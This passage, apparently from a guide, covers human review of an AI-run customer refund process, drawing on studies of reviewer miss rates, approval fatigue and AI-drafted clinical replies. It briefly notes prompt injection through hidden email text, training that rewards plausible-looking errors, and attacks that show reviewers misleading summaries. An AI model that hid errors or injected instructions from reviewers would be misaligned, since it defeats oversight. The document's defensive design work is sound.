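| Step | Maximum plausible harm | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Store the message | 800 customers get no answer | Keeping the original emails |
| 2. Classify it | A formal complaint misses its legal deadline | A separate check for complaints |
| 3. Read the order | The model learns a home address and puts it in a reply | Withholding the address |
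| 4. Decide eligibility: grant | $10,000 in wrong refunds | The cap |
| 4. Decide eligibility: refuse | 800 or more customers lose money they are owed | A person confirming each refusal |
| 5. Set the amount | $126,000 if small errors go unnoticed for 90 days | A daily check against the policy |
| 6. Draft the reply | The same as step 9, if nobody checks the draft | Holding it until someone releases it |
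| 7. Approve | $48,000 in wrong refunds | A delay before payment |
| 8. Pay | $1,200 for one refund, $10,000 for a repeated fault | The cap |
| 9. Send the reply | A dangerous person learns where a customer lives | Withholding the address |
| 10. Close the ticket | 800 customers' requests end unanswered | Reopening the tickets |

The figure for step 5 does not use the two-day detection time, because small overpayments are hard to notice. It also depends on supervisors approving most of the refunds without noticing the extra $5, since refunds paid without approval would reach the cap at about 80 payments a day.

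The possible loss is higher for approving than for paying because the cap covers only unapproved refunds. If a model did the approving, every refund would count as approved and the cap would no longer limit losses. A second cap on all refunds would help only a little, because it would have to exceed the roughly $16,800 the retailer pays out on an ordinary day, when it grants 70% of requests. A cap of $20,000 a day would reduce the possible loss over two days from $48,000 to $40,000.

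## What a reviewer must see to approve a step

Some of the retailer's safeguards work only if a person notices a mistake, so the last field on the map, reviewer evidence, records what that person needs to see.

An entry in this field should give a competent reviewer enough information and time to tell a right proposal from a wrong one, and the power to refuse a wrong one. A request that reads "Refund $60 to this customer?" isn't enough, because it would look the same if the model had picked the wrong order. Adding the email and the order record might be enough, but not if 40 requests are waiting and the supervisor has 20 minutes, or 30 seconds for each. Even excellent evidence won't help if her manager complains whenever she refuses a request.

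The retailer can test the reviewer before relying on her. Staff take 50 old requests whose correct outcome they know, put a wrong order or amount into ten of them, and count how many of the ten she catches in her usual review time.

### Explanations, confidence scores and activity traces

An explanation is the model's account of why it proposes something, such as "The kettle arrived cracked within the return period, so a refund is due." The model could write the same sentence after misreading the purchase date. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether or not it was right. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. So an explanation that points to the date on the receipt may be useful,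 but a paragraph of argument probably isn't.

A confidence score estimates how likely the model is to be right. If a score of 0.94 is accurate, about six in every hundred proposals with that score are wrong, but the supervisor can't tell from the score whether this is one of them. Scores are more useful for choosing which proposals she should look at.

An activity trace lists everything the agent read and did, in order. It usually contains the evidence the reviewer needs, but she has to find it among dozens of entries, and the trace doesn't flag records that the agent should have opened but didn't.

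### What the evidence should contain

For most steps, the reviewer needs five things:

- The exact change: the amount, the card and the full text of any message, taken from the pending request and not from the model's description of it.
- The source records: the customer's own words, the order and the payment history.
- The rule applied: the wording of the policy clause, and its date.
- Whatever is missing or contradictory, such as an absent photo or two different delivery dates.
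- What happens next if she approves, if she refuses, and if she doesn't answer.

Requests often describe an operation without its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of those, the request was uninformative. For instance, a prompt to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. At the retailer, "Set status to approved" would have the same fault, because it doesn't mention that this status releases a payment.

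Missing information is particularly easy to overlook. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several AI systems on them. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. In all seven that they missed, Litvak had deleted something. He tested only AI systems, but a supervisor has the same difficulty, because an absent photo leaves nothing on the screen to look wrong. An ordinary program can help by checking each case for the inputs that the map lists as required.

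*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the agent pause if nobody answers an approval request, and that the request make this clear. It also recommends a "modify" button. Without one, a supervisor who spots a $5 error must either approve it or send the whole case back.

### Why the model's own summary can hide the error

Suppose a customer writes, "I bought the kettle in January and the replacement you sent in May is cracked." The model mistakes May for the purchase date, concludes that the return period hasn't ended, and writes the summary "Bought in May, within the return period." The summary agrees with the proposal because both come from the same misreading. Hidden instructions in an email can also affect both.

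Training may make this worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to human judges, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people don't spot. The paper is about AI-written research, and a refund is much easier to check, but training also rewards summaries that sound right.

Asking a second model to check the summary doesn't fully solve this. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence. Attackers could also exploit summaries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to show human reviewers harmless-looking summaries.

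A summary can still save time as an index, with each statement next to the record that supports it. An ordinary program should fetch those records directly, so that the model supplies only an order number or a clause number. The model still determines which records the supervisor sees. If it supplies the wrong order number, the program will display the wrong order, so the screen should also list the customer's other recent purchases.

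### The FDA's version of the test

Under a 2016 US law, software that gives recommendations to health professionals can be exempt from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) regulation of medical devices if it meets four criteria. The fourth requires that the software be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that she relies mainly on her own judgment.

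The current text is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced the 2022 version. FDA published it on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January, according to the agency's presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). For software to meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that it identify the medical information it needs and describe in plain language how its developers built and validated it. The output should also show what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected data. Developers should put the information most important to the decision first and keep further detail available, to avoid overloading the reader.

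Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet the criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis. In Faruq and Deoras's example, a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems can pass, but the same program fails if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. An alarm for sepsis or stroke also fails. If software fails the criterion, the FDA oversees it as a device rather than banning it.

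The 2022 guidance considered urgency under the third criterion, which concerns whether software supports a professional's judgment or replaces it. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA hasn't changed its overall approach and still hasn't defined "time critical". The new position seems more logical, since a lack of time can prevent someone from checking.

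The FDA's criterion is weaker than the test for a workflow map in one respect. It concerns what the software is intended to enable, while a retailer should want to know whether its supervisors actually catch mistakes. The FDA's guidance, which isn't binding, mentions usability testing only as something developers may need in some cases.

### Experiments on checking

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four approval screens. Eighty volunteers, 20 per screen, each judged 12 actions proposed by an agent. Six of the actions broke a restriction the user had set. In the paper's main example, the user lets the agent send an auditor "summary totals only", and the agent asks to send a harmlessly named file that it built from the raw invoices.

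| What the screen showed | Wrong actions approved | Right actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen combined facts already in the log into one statement, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor, and highlighted the log entries behind it. Most of the improvement came from giving people the information at all. The benefit of organising it is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the rate of wrong approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last screen than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8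 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either screen.

Every statement in this experiment was accurate. In a separate test, the monitoring program that produces the statements missed 13 of 120 violations, so a real reviewer would sometimes see a screen without the crucial connection. Hossain and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people notice when a statement is wrong.

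The share of right actions approved matters at the retailer because most proposals there are right. If 8 of the day's 400 proposals are wrong, a supervisor who performed like the volunteers with the best screen would stop about 6 of them but also block about 56 right ones. Half of what the volunteers saw was wrong, so a supervisor who rarely sees a mistake would probably refuse much less often than they did, but she may also miss more of the wrong proposals.

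Other studies support showing reviewers source passages rather than explanations. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers that contained known errors, using either the full document, passages retrieved by a search program, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages did about as well as those with the full document, and worked faster. People with the explanations were also fast, but they trusted the explanations too much and were less accurate.

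Sources help only if people see them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study in which people could click to reveal two passages of evidence for each claim. Although evidence was their main way of checking, only 64% opened both passages every time. A link can also give false reassurance. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues found that providing sources made people more confident in their answers. Those who checked the sources were better at judging the AI's answers, though some over-reliance remained. The passage that settles the case should therefore already be open on the supervisor's screen.

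Showing reviewers the source doesn't always prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside what they believed were an AI's suggested ratings. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

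Reviewers sometimes do better. In a randomised trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant invented findings in 6.5% of a model's responses. Doctors overseeing the model usually identified them, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall. This may be because an invented finding contradicts something in the patient's file, while a mammogram rating is a matter of judgment. Similarly, a reviewer can usually check a refund amount against records but has to judge whether a scratch counts as damage.

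One remedy for automation bias is to ask for the person's judgment before revealing the model's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research from 2021 that found this reduces over-reliance. *Justified or Just Convincing?* adds that such methods make people follow wrong advice less often but don't make them better at telling when the advice is right. They also take time, since the supervisor has to work out every refund herself. The retailer could do this for one request in 20 and compare her answers with the model's.

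Planting known errors tests whether the checking works. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this for AI developers, who would plant flaws such as a backdoor in a program and count how many get past both automated monitors and people. The retailer could add a few wrong refunds to the queue each week, as long as the payment program can't pay them. It should plant a reasonable number before trusting the result, because a supervisor who catches all of the first 20 could still be missing up to about 14% of such errors (the one-sided 95% confidence limit).

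*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most of this research uses artificial tasks. The findings may not apply to someone who has approved refunds for six years, which is another reason for the retailer to test its own staff.

### Approval fatigue

People who receive too many requests start approving them without reading. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time.

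*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest experiment, published when Anthropic replaced routine approvals in its coding agent with an automated check. While 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, Anthropic replaced the text of an ordinary approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

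Anthropic had an interest in this result, and the testers weren't risking their own code. Fatigue explains only some of the misses, because about 83% of people missed the command even when fresh. Another factor may be that people object more readily to something they can understand. In Anthropic's usage data, users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, although plans may simply be wrong more often.

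Asking people for approval less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked about every action approved 40.3% of those seven. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never", which cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. When the agent asked this group about an action beyond its task, they approved it 66.8% of the time.

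The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the people with rules saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about, and Yan didn't assign the last recruits at random. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Most people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have found helpful, but far fewer let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer's attention as limited. A reviewer may read each request when there are only five, but by the three-hundredth she is likely to click "approve" by habit. Sending her more requests can therefore make a system less safe.

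### Short requests or sufficient ones

A supervisor can read a short request in seconds, but it may not contain enough information for her to catch a mistake. A request that does takes longer to review, and 400 of those a day may exhaust her. At the median times Hossain and colleagues measured, 400 requests would take about 1.8 hours with the short description and 3.7 hours with the best screen.

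The retailer can resolve much of this conflict by asking reviewers to approve fewer steps and showing them more about each. Suppose it issues the 200 smallest refunds without approval. These average $25, so together they reach its $5,000 daily cap on unapproved refunds. Reviewing the other 200 requests with the best screen would then take about 1.8 hours, the same time as glancing at all 400. Staff can check a sample of the unapproved refunds afterwards.

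The evidence also differs by step:

| Step | What a reviewer must see | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Store the message | Emails received, compared with tickets created | Daily |
| 2. Classify it | The customer's words beside the chosen reason | In a sample, but every possible formal complaint the same day |
| 3. Read the order | The email beside all the customer's recent orders | At approval |
| 4. Decide eligibility: grant | Purchase date, photo and policy clause | At approval |
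| 4. Decide eligibility: refuse | The same, with the whole email open | At approval, for every refusal |
| 5. Set the amount | Item price, delivery charge and earlier refunds | At approval |
| 6. Draft the reply | The full text | At approval |
| 7. Approve | The evidence for steps 3 to 6 on one screen | Before any payment or reply |
| 8. Pay | The payment provider's record beside the approved amount | Daily |
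| 9. Send the reply | The sent text beside the approved text | In a sample |
| 10. Close the ticket | Tickets closed without a payment or a reply | Daily |

An ordinary program can do most of the daily comparisons and show a person only the mismatches.

### The approval screen for a $95 refund

A customer's toaster has arrived broken, and the model proposes a refund of $95. Its summary reads, "Item arrived damaged. The refund complies with the policy." The supervisor's screen might look like this, with all the details invented:

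| Part of the screen | What it shows | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Pay $95.00 to the card used for the order, then send the reply below | Payment program |
| Amount | Toaster $90.00, delivery $5.00; no earlier refund as of 14:02 | Order database, payment provider |
| Customer's words | "The lever had snapped off when I opened the box", with the full email and photo | Mail server |
| Other recent orders | None in the last 90 days | Order database |
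| Rule | "For damaged goods we refund the price of the item, excluding delivery" | Current refund policy |
| Missing or contradictory | Customer gives delivery as 2 May, courier as 28 April; both are within the return period | Ordinary program |
| If approved | The money leaves at once, and only the customer can return it | Workflow map |
| If refused or unanswered | No payment and no reply; the ticket stays open | Workflow map |

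The model's summary is wrong because the policy excludes the $5 delivery charge. The supervisor can see this because the amount and the rule are shown close together. She changes the refund to $90 and approves it. If the request had shown only "$95, damaged toaster", she would have had no reason to object.

The screen shows the email as plain text, so any white-on-white instructions become visible. The summary stays collapsed at the bottom until she has decided. Her approval covers only this payment and this reply. If either changes afterwards, the program must ask her again, as Hossain and colleagues also recommend. The draft reply still promises $95, so changing the amount must also reopen the draft.

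### When no evidence would be enough

In the earlier example, a woman has left a violent partner but still shares an account with him. If an email from the address on that account asks where the courier will collect a broken kettle, either of them may have written it.

The supervisor can look at the email, the order and the account history, but they will be the same in both cases. More time or more questions won't help much, because he probably knows her date of birth and the price of the kettle, and he may answer the phone number on the account.

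Approval is therefore the wrong safeguard for this step. It would also leave the supervisor to blame for a mistake she could not have detected. The retailer should keep addresses out of all its replies, including those that staff write. The reply can say that the courier will collect the kettle from the delivery address, which anyone who lives there already knows.

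## Why a model may be allowed to draft but not to send

In the refund process, a model can write the reply at step 6, but a supervisor has to approve it before the mail program sends it at step 9. A manager might find this inconsistent. If the model writes well enough to draft, surely it writes well enough to send? The case for treating the two steps differently rests on four premises:

1. The same model, with the same error rate, writes the text in both cases.
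2. An unsent draft affects nobody outside the company.
3. Sending the text informs or commits someone, and nobody can recall it.
4. A check between drafting and sending catches enough errors to matter.

If these are all true, drafting is safer than sending even when the same model does both. Safety then depends on the step and its surroundings as well as on the model, so an accuracy figure for the model alone isn't enough to decide whether it may send.

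A company can't judge how a model would do alone from the replies its staff have sent, even though clicking "send" doesn't alter the text. Staff discard drafts they dislike, and they also decide whether to reply at all. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the activity logs of 75 health workers in New York, whose software drafted an answer to every patient message. Some 80% of the messages never got a reply. If the model had sent its drafts, most would have gone to people whom the staff didn't answer. A step labelled "Send the reply" can therefore include an unlisted decision about whether to reply, which may need its own line on the map.

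### What a draft can do before anyone sends it

A draft can influence the person who reviews it through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting point. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) cites research showing that translators who correct machine output sometimes make light changes to a flawed sentence when they should rebuild it, and that correcting a poor draft can take more effort than translating from scratch. If a draft to one of the retailer's customers begins "Unfortunately, your return period has ended", a clerk may polish the apology before she thinks to check the date.

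Other evidence is harder to interpret. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people edited scientific abstracts without knowing who had written them, and changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI's abstracts than in those by humans. The AI's abstracts may have needed less work. Editors with doctorates, however, changed the AI's abstracts more.

A draft can also end up in an official record. Say the ticket system saves every version of a reply, including one that promises $95 for the broken toaster. The supervisor corrects the amount to $90, but a month later another clerk finds the first version and tells the customer that the retailer had offered $95. The retailer should store drafts outside the ticket or label them clearly as unapproved.

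The model also has to read something before it can write a draft. Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, describe a pilot at Ohio State University's medical center in which the model received only the patient's preferred name, pharmacy, age, allergies and future appointments for general messages. The reasons included privacy, cost and limits on processing time. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, kept real patient messages on a secure server and gave commercial models only messages that were partly synthetic. These restrictions protect patients at the drafting step, but they also leave the model with less information for a useful reply.

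Sometimes a draft contains confidential information that its recipient shouldn't see. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with messages from teenage patients and from adults writing on their behalf. In two cases, the draft disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for. If the model can't send the draft, a reviewer can remove such information before a parent sees it, but only if the reviewer recognises what that particular parent shouldn't know.

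If a company sets its software to send a draft after an hour unless somebody objects, the map should list this as a send step with a delay rather than a drafting step, because nobody has to approve the message before it goes out.

An administrator can leave several drafts in a test copy of the system for a week, then check whether any of the text has reached a customer, another program or a permanent record. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* similarly recommends testing message tools in an environment isolated from live patient records.

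### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. A chatbot there said that customers who had travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked flights in both directions at full price and applied six days after the first booking. Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

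In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by British Columbia's small-claims Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The chatbot's answer had linked to the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

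He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. The damages should have been 670.88 by the ruling's own itemised figures, but two of its additions are each off by ten dollars, which shows that documents written by people need checking too.

The award was based on negligent misrepresentation, which doesn't require the chatbot to have made a contract. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Customers can't rely on a draft they have never seen, so Air Canada would not have been liable for negligent misrepresentation if the same mistake had stayed in an unsent draft.

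The ruling made Air Canada pay roughly what keeping the chatbot's promise would have cost, though it didn't require the airline to honour a contract. An employee had admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot's words were misleading, and noted the problem so that the company could update the chatbot. An update could help later customers, but Moffatt had already bought the tickets and flown.

The case has limits as a precedent. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never gave to the tribunal, so a company that submits clear terms might do better. The airline didn't explain what kind of chatbot it used, so the wrong answer may have been fixed text rather than a language model's output.

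### How often doctors catch errors in drafts

Clinics provide the most direct evidence on whether people catch mistakes in drafted replies. In April 2023, Epic, which makes medical records software, announced a pilot of AI-drafted answers to the messages patients send their doctors through a website called a patient portal. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care* reports that many US health systems have since introduced the feature broadly. The clinician sees the patient's message and a draft, and can edit the draft or write a new reply.

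Biro and colleagues tested this check in a simulation, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained significant errors. One misspelled the name of a drug, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed the signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

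In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians missed an average of about two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 65% missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Only one physician corrected all four faulty drafts. Even so, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

These figures also imply that, for each error, at least 20% of the physicians edited the draft but left the mistake in. A retailer shouldn't treat an edit as proof that someone checked the facts.

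The experiment was small, and no real patients were waiting for an answer. The figures also don't show how often the same physicians would have overlooked a blood clot when writing without a draft. But they still cast doubt on the premise that a check catches enough errors to matter.

As an illustration, if 5% of the retailer's 400 daily drafts are wrong, supervisors receive 20 wrong drafts. At that miss rate of two thirds, they stop about 7 and let about 13 go out. A moderately better model, wrong 3% of the time, would do at least as well with nobody checking, sending 12 wrong replies a day.

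A weak check is more useful against a fault that repeats. If a model starts promising every customer $1,200, a supervisor who misses two thirds of wrong replies has less than a 2% chance of missing all of the first ten, assuming each miss is independent. But if she doesn't know that the policy excludes delivery charges, her misses won't be independent, and she may approve the same extra $5 every time.

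Human review can also work much better than it did in this experiment. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This may be because a reviewer can compare a transcript with what someone dictated, whereas a physician reading a well-written reply has to think of the diagnosis it left out.

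### Drafts in working clinics

In live use, clinicians ignore many of the drafts. Seven of the 23 studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed took place in working clinics, and average use was no higher than 20%. In one of them, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found that adoption was low in live pilots and that drafts almost always needed edits before sending. Use was higher at a hospital outside the English-speaking world, where clinicians used the draft as a template in 58% of cases, according to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*.

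When staff use fewer drafts, fewer errors get out. If the retailer's staff used 80 of the 400 drafts, and 5% of those were wrong, they would miss about three wrong replies a day instead of 13. This assumes that staff are equally likely to discard good and bad drafts, but they may well accept a fluent draft with one wrong date more readily than a clumsy one with no mistakes. A retailer that has paid for a drafting tool will also want staff to use it.

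The tools haven't clearly saved time either. Hu and colleagues found no significant change in reply times, and in one study clinicians spent longer reading. At the hospital outside the English-speaking world, extra reading cancelled out the faster writing. In New York, staff finished with messages 6.76% sooner, although each message took slightly more steps. Some clinicians did report less exhaustion, which is a real benefit even without time savings.

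In Ohio State's pilot, two of the six physician volunteers left early, and the other four all voted against adopting the tool because reviewing and editing drafts added to their mental effort. Two physicians later assessed 201 drafts from the pilot. Lee and colleagues report that 26.4% had only strengths, 27.4% had only weaknesses and the rest had both. The tool used GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model.

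Saving time can affect safety because most of the work left after a model drafts a message is checking it. If a manager expects drafts to halve the time per message, supervisors can meet that target most easily by reading less carefully.

### The Dartmouth study of editing

Seegmiller and colleagues at Dartmouth College tried to estimate how much editing drafts would need. They collected about 146,000 conversations from a rural hospital system and used about 144,000 of them as training data, but they scored drafts on only three sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages.

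A program compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written. It calculated precision (*P*), the share of the draft that she could keep, and recall (*R*), the share of her reply that the draft already contained. It then combined them:

score = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*)

For example, if a clinician can keep two of a draft's ten sentences, and these cover two of the five she wants to send, then *P* is 0.2, *R* is 0.4, and the score is about 0.27.

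The best models scored 0.25 to 0.26, which the researchers interpret as a 25–26% reduction in editing. But that reduction is relative to a useless draft of the same length. In the example, the clinician would delete eight sentences and write three, for 11 changes. A useless draft would need 15, so this one needs 27% fewer. Starting from a blank page, she would only write five sentences. Deleting is quicker than writing, so the draft might still help, but the score doesn't measure whether it does.

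A low score also doesn't mean that a draft is wrong. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, it scored only 0.24. Much of the editing probably reflects differences in style and judgment.

The more worrying finding is that small models without special training or prompts asked about symptoms in 2% of their replies, while clinicians did so in 36%. The same models offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who was taking medicine for acid reflux and reported persistent nausea. The draft suggested changing her diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer might find nothing false in the dietary advice, so to catch the problem she would have to notice the missing question.

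Extra training helped with this, and the researchers' own method raised the share of replies with symptom questions to 29%. They haven't yet measured how long editing takes or what happens to patients. Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, told the university that he doesn't expect portals to reply without clinician review.

Better models produce better drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 cancer patients' messages and preferred those from two hospital-run models to Epic's. The advantage was larger for completeness and empathy than for correctness, and the researchers still consider human review necessary.

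High ratings for a model's drafts don't by themselves show that it should be allowed to send them. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study in which health professionals preferred a chatbot's answers to physicians' in 78.6% of evaluations. The review still recommends that a clinician check and edit every draft, partly because the study used questions from a public forum, without complete medical histories.

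### When approval becomes a formality

Approval is a formality when the replies sent contain as many errors as the drafts. This happens when supervisors lack the evidence, time or power to reject a bad draft. The process still looks safe, but a supervisor's name is now attached to each mistake.

The retailer can decide how good the check has to be with a simple calculation:

wrong replies sent = drafts used × share that are wrong × share of wrong drafts that reviewers miss

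If the retailer can accept five wrong replies a day from 400 drafts, and 5% of drafts are wrong, supervisors can miss at most a quarter of the wrong ones. If they miss two thirds, as the physicians did, no more than about 1.9% of drafts can be wrong. The retailer can measure the error rate by having someone carefully examine a sample of drafts, and the miss rate by planting errors. Counting mistakes isn't enough, though, because they differ in severity.

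If supervisors catch almost nothing, the model is in effect sending the replies. The retailer should then list the model as the actor at step 9 and estimate the harm as if there were no approval.

### Messages that can go out without review

Nobody needs to review every copy of a fixed template, because someone has already reviewed the text. With five reasons for a return and three outcomes, the retailer has only 15 standard replies, and a manager can read them all in one sitting. A model writes new text for each reply, so she can't review it in advance.

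Appointment reminders work the same way. An ordinary program inserts a name, date and time from the calendar. Clinics also send reminders about vaccinations and screening. Guo and colleagues list a dozen studies that link patient portal messages to higher uptake of these services, along with others that found no benefit. A nurse who had to read thousands of nearly identical reminders would have less attention for free-text replies.

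Templates can still do harm. If Air Canada's chatbot was using one, it may have given many customers the same wrong answer. A reminder can reveal a patient's visit to a fertility clinic to a partner who shares the phone. Whoever approves a template should compare it with the current policy, consider who else might read it, and review it again whenever the policy changes.

Two arrangements look like fixed templates but need more care. If a model picks the template, the customer can get the wrong message, such as a refusal when the retailer meant to pay, even if every template is acceptable on its own. If the model fills a blank in the template with its own explanation, the message is free text and needs the same review as any other draft.

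### Drafts that are too risky to produce

For some messages, such as urgent ones, the retailer shouldn't ask a model for a draft. When a patient describes the signs of a blood clot, the right response may be to phone her at once, but a finished draft on the screen makes the job look like editing. If a customer writes that her new kettle has burned her child, the software should alert a member of staff without offering a draft.

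Angry or distressed messages are also risky for AI to answer. One study in the review by Hu and colleagues compared AI and clinician replies to 50 negative messages from patients. The AI's replies were about three times as long, and the researchers warned that these replies could escalate emotional conversations.

In other cases, drafting is a poor choice because a proper reply requires a customer's medical details or hidden home address, which would go to the model and perhaps to another company. Drafting is also a poor choice when no reviewer could tell a good reply from a harmful one.

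The software has to recognise these messages before it can withhold a draft, and it will sometimes fail. It should withhold a draft whenever there is doubt, since a clerk loses only a few minutes if the draft is withheld unnecessarily.

### Delayed sending

Delayed sending is a middle course between requiring approval and sending at once. The software holds each reply for a set time, then sends it unless someone stops it. This saves supervisors a great deal of work, but a reply that nobody has looked at goes out just as if somebody had approved it.

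If the retailer sends 400 replies over a ten-hour day and holds each for two hours, about 80 are waiting at any moment. A clerk who discovers that the model has been giving out the wrong return address can stop those 80 but can't recall the earlier ones. If staff take the usual two days to notice, the delay would protect only about a tenth of the 800 customers affected.

It is even less effective against isolated errors unless people use the time to check the replies. A supervisor who samples 40 of the 400 replies would see about two of the 20 wrong ones. If she missed errors as often as the physicians did, she would stop fewer than one on average.

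An ordinary program can make better use of the delay. It can hold back any reply whose amount differs from the payment record, or freeze the whole queue if thirty replies suddenly contain the same unfamiliar link. The delay also lets a customer cancel a waiting reply by writing again to say she has found the missing part.

The delay before sending should count only time when someone is on duty, because a two-hour delay that starts at midnight, when nobody is working, postpones the message without giving anyone a chance to stop it. As with payments, the delay also has to apply to every way a message can be sent, including any tool that an agent can call directly.

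For the refund process, the retailer might settle on these rules:

| Message | Who writes it | How it goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement of the request | Fixed text | At once |
| Confirmation that a refund has been paid | Template, with the amount from the payment provider | At once, after the payment |
| Request for a missing order number | Model picks one of three fixed texts | After two working hours, unless someone stops it |
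| Reply granting a refund | Model | After approval |
| Reply refusing a refund | Model | After approval |
| Reply about an injury or a threat | Staff, without a draft | When staff send it |

The row for refusals is the most debatable. A well-written draft could bias the supervisor toward refusing, and a customer who receives a refusal may give up money she is owed. The retailer could reduce this risk by having an employee decide eligibility before asking the model for a draft.

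## Why classification, drafting, approval and logging are kept apart

The rules for replies let a model write and leave the release to someone else. The same idea extends to the rest of the refund process. Most of the work falls into four functions, each with a different output:

| Function | Output | What it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | A label from a fixed list, such as "damaged" or "possible fraud" | One field on the ticket |
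| Drafting | A proposed text or action | The drafts folder |
| Approval | A recorded yes or no to one specific proposal | The status of that proposal |
| Logging | A record of what each actor read, decided and changed | The log, and only by adding to it |

None of these functions moves money or sends a message. The payment program and the mail program do that after an approval.

Classification covers the label at step 2 and also the eligibility decision at step 4, because that decision is a choice between two options, "eligible" and "not eligible". Setting the amount and writing the reply are both drafting, since each produces a proposal. Approval is step 7. Logging has no separate line on the map because it has to happen at every step.

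A single model could read the email, classify it as genuine, draft a reply, approve the reply and log the approval. That would be simpler to buy and install, but much harder to test or control.

### Measuring each function's errors

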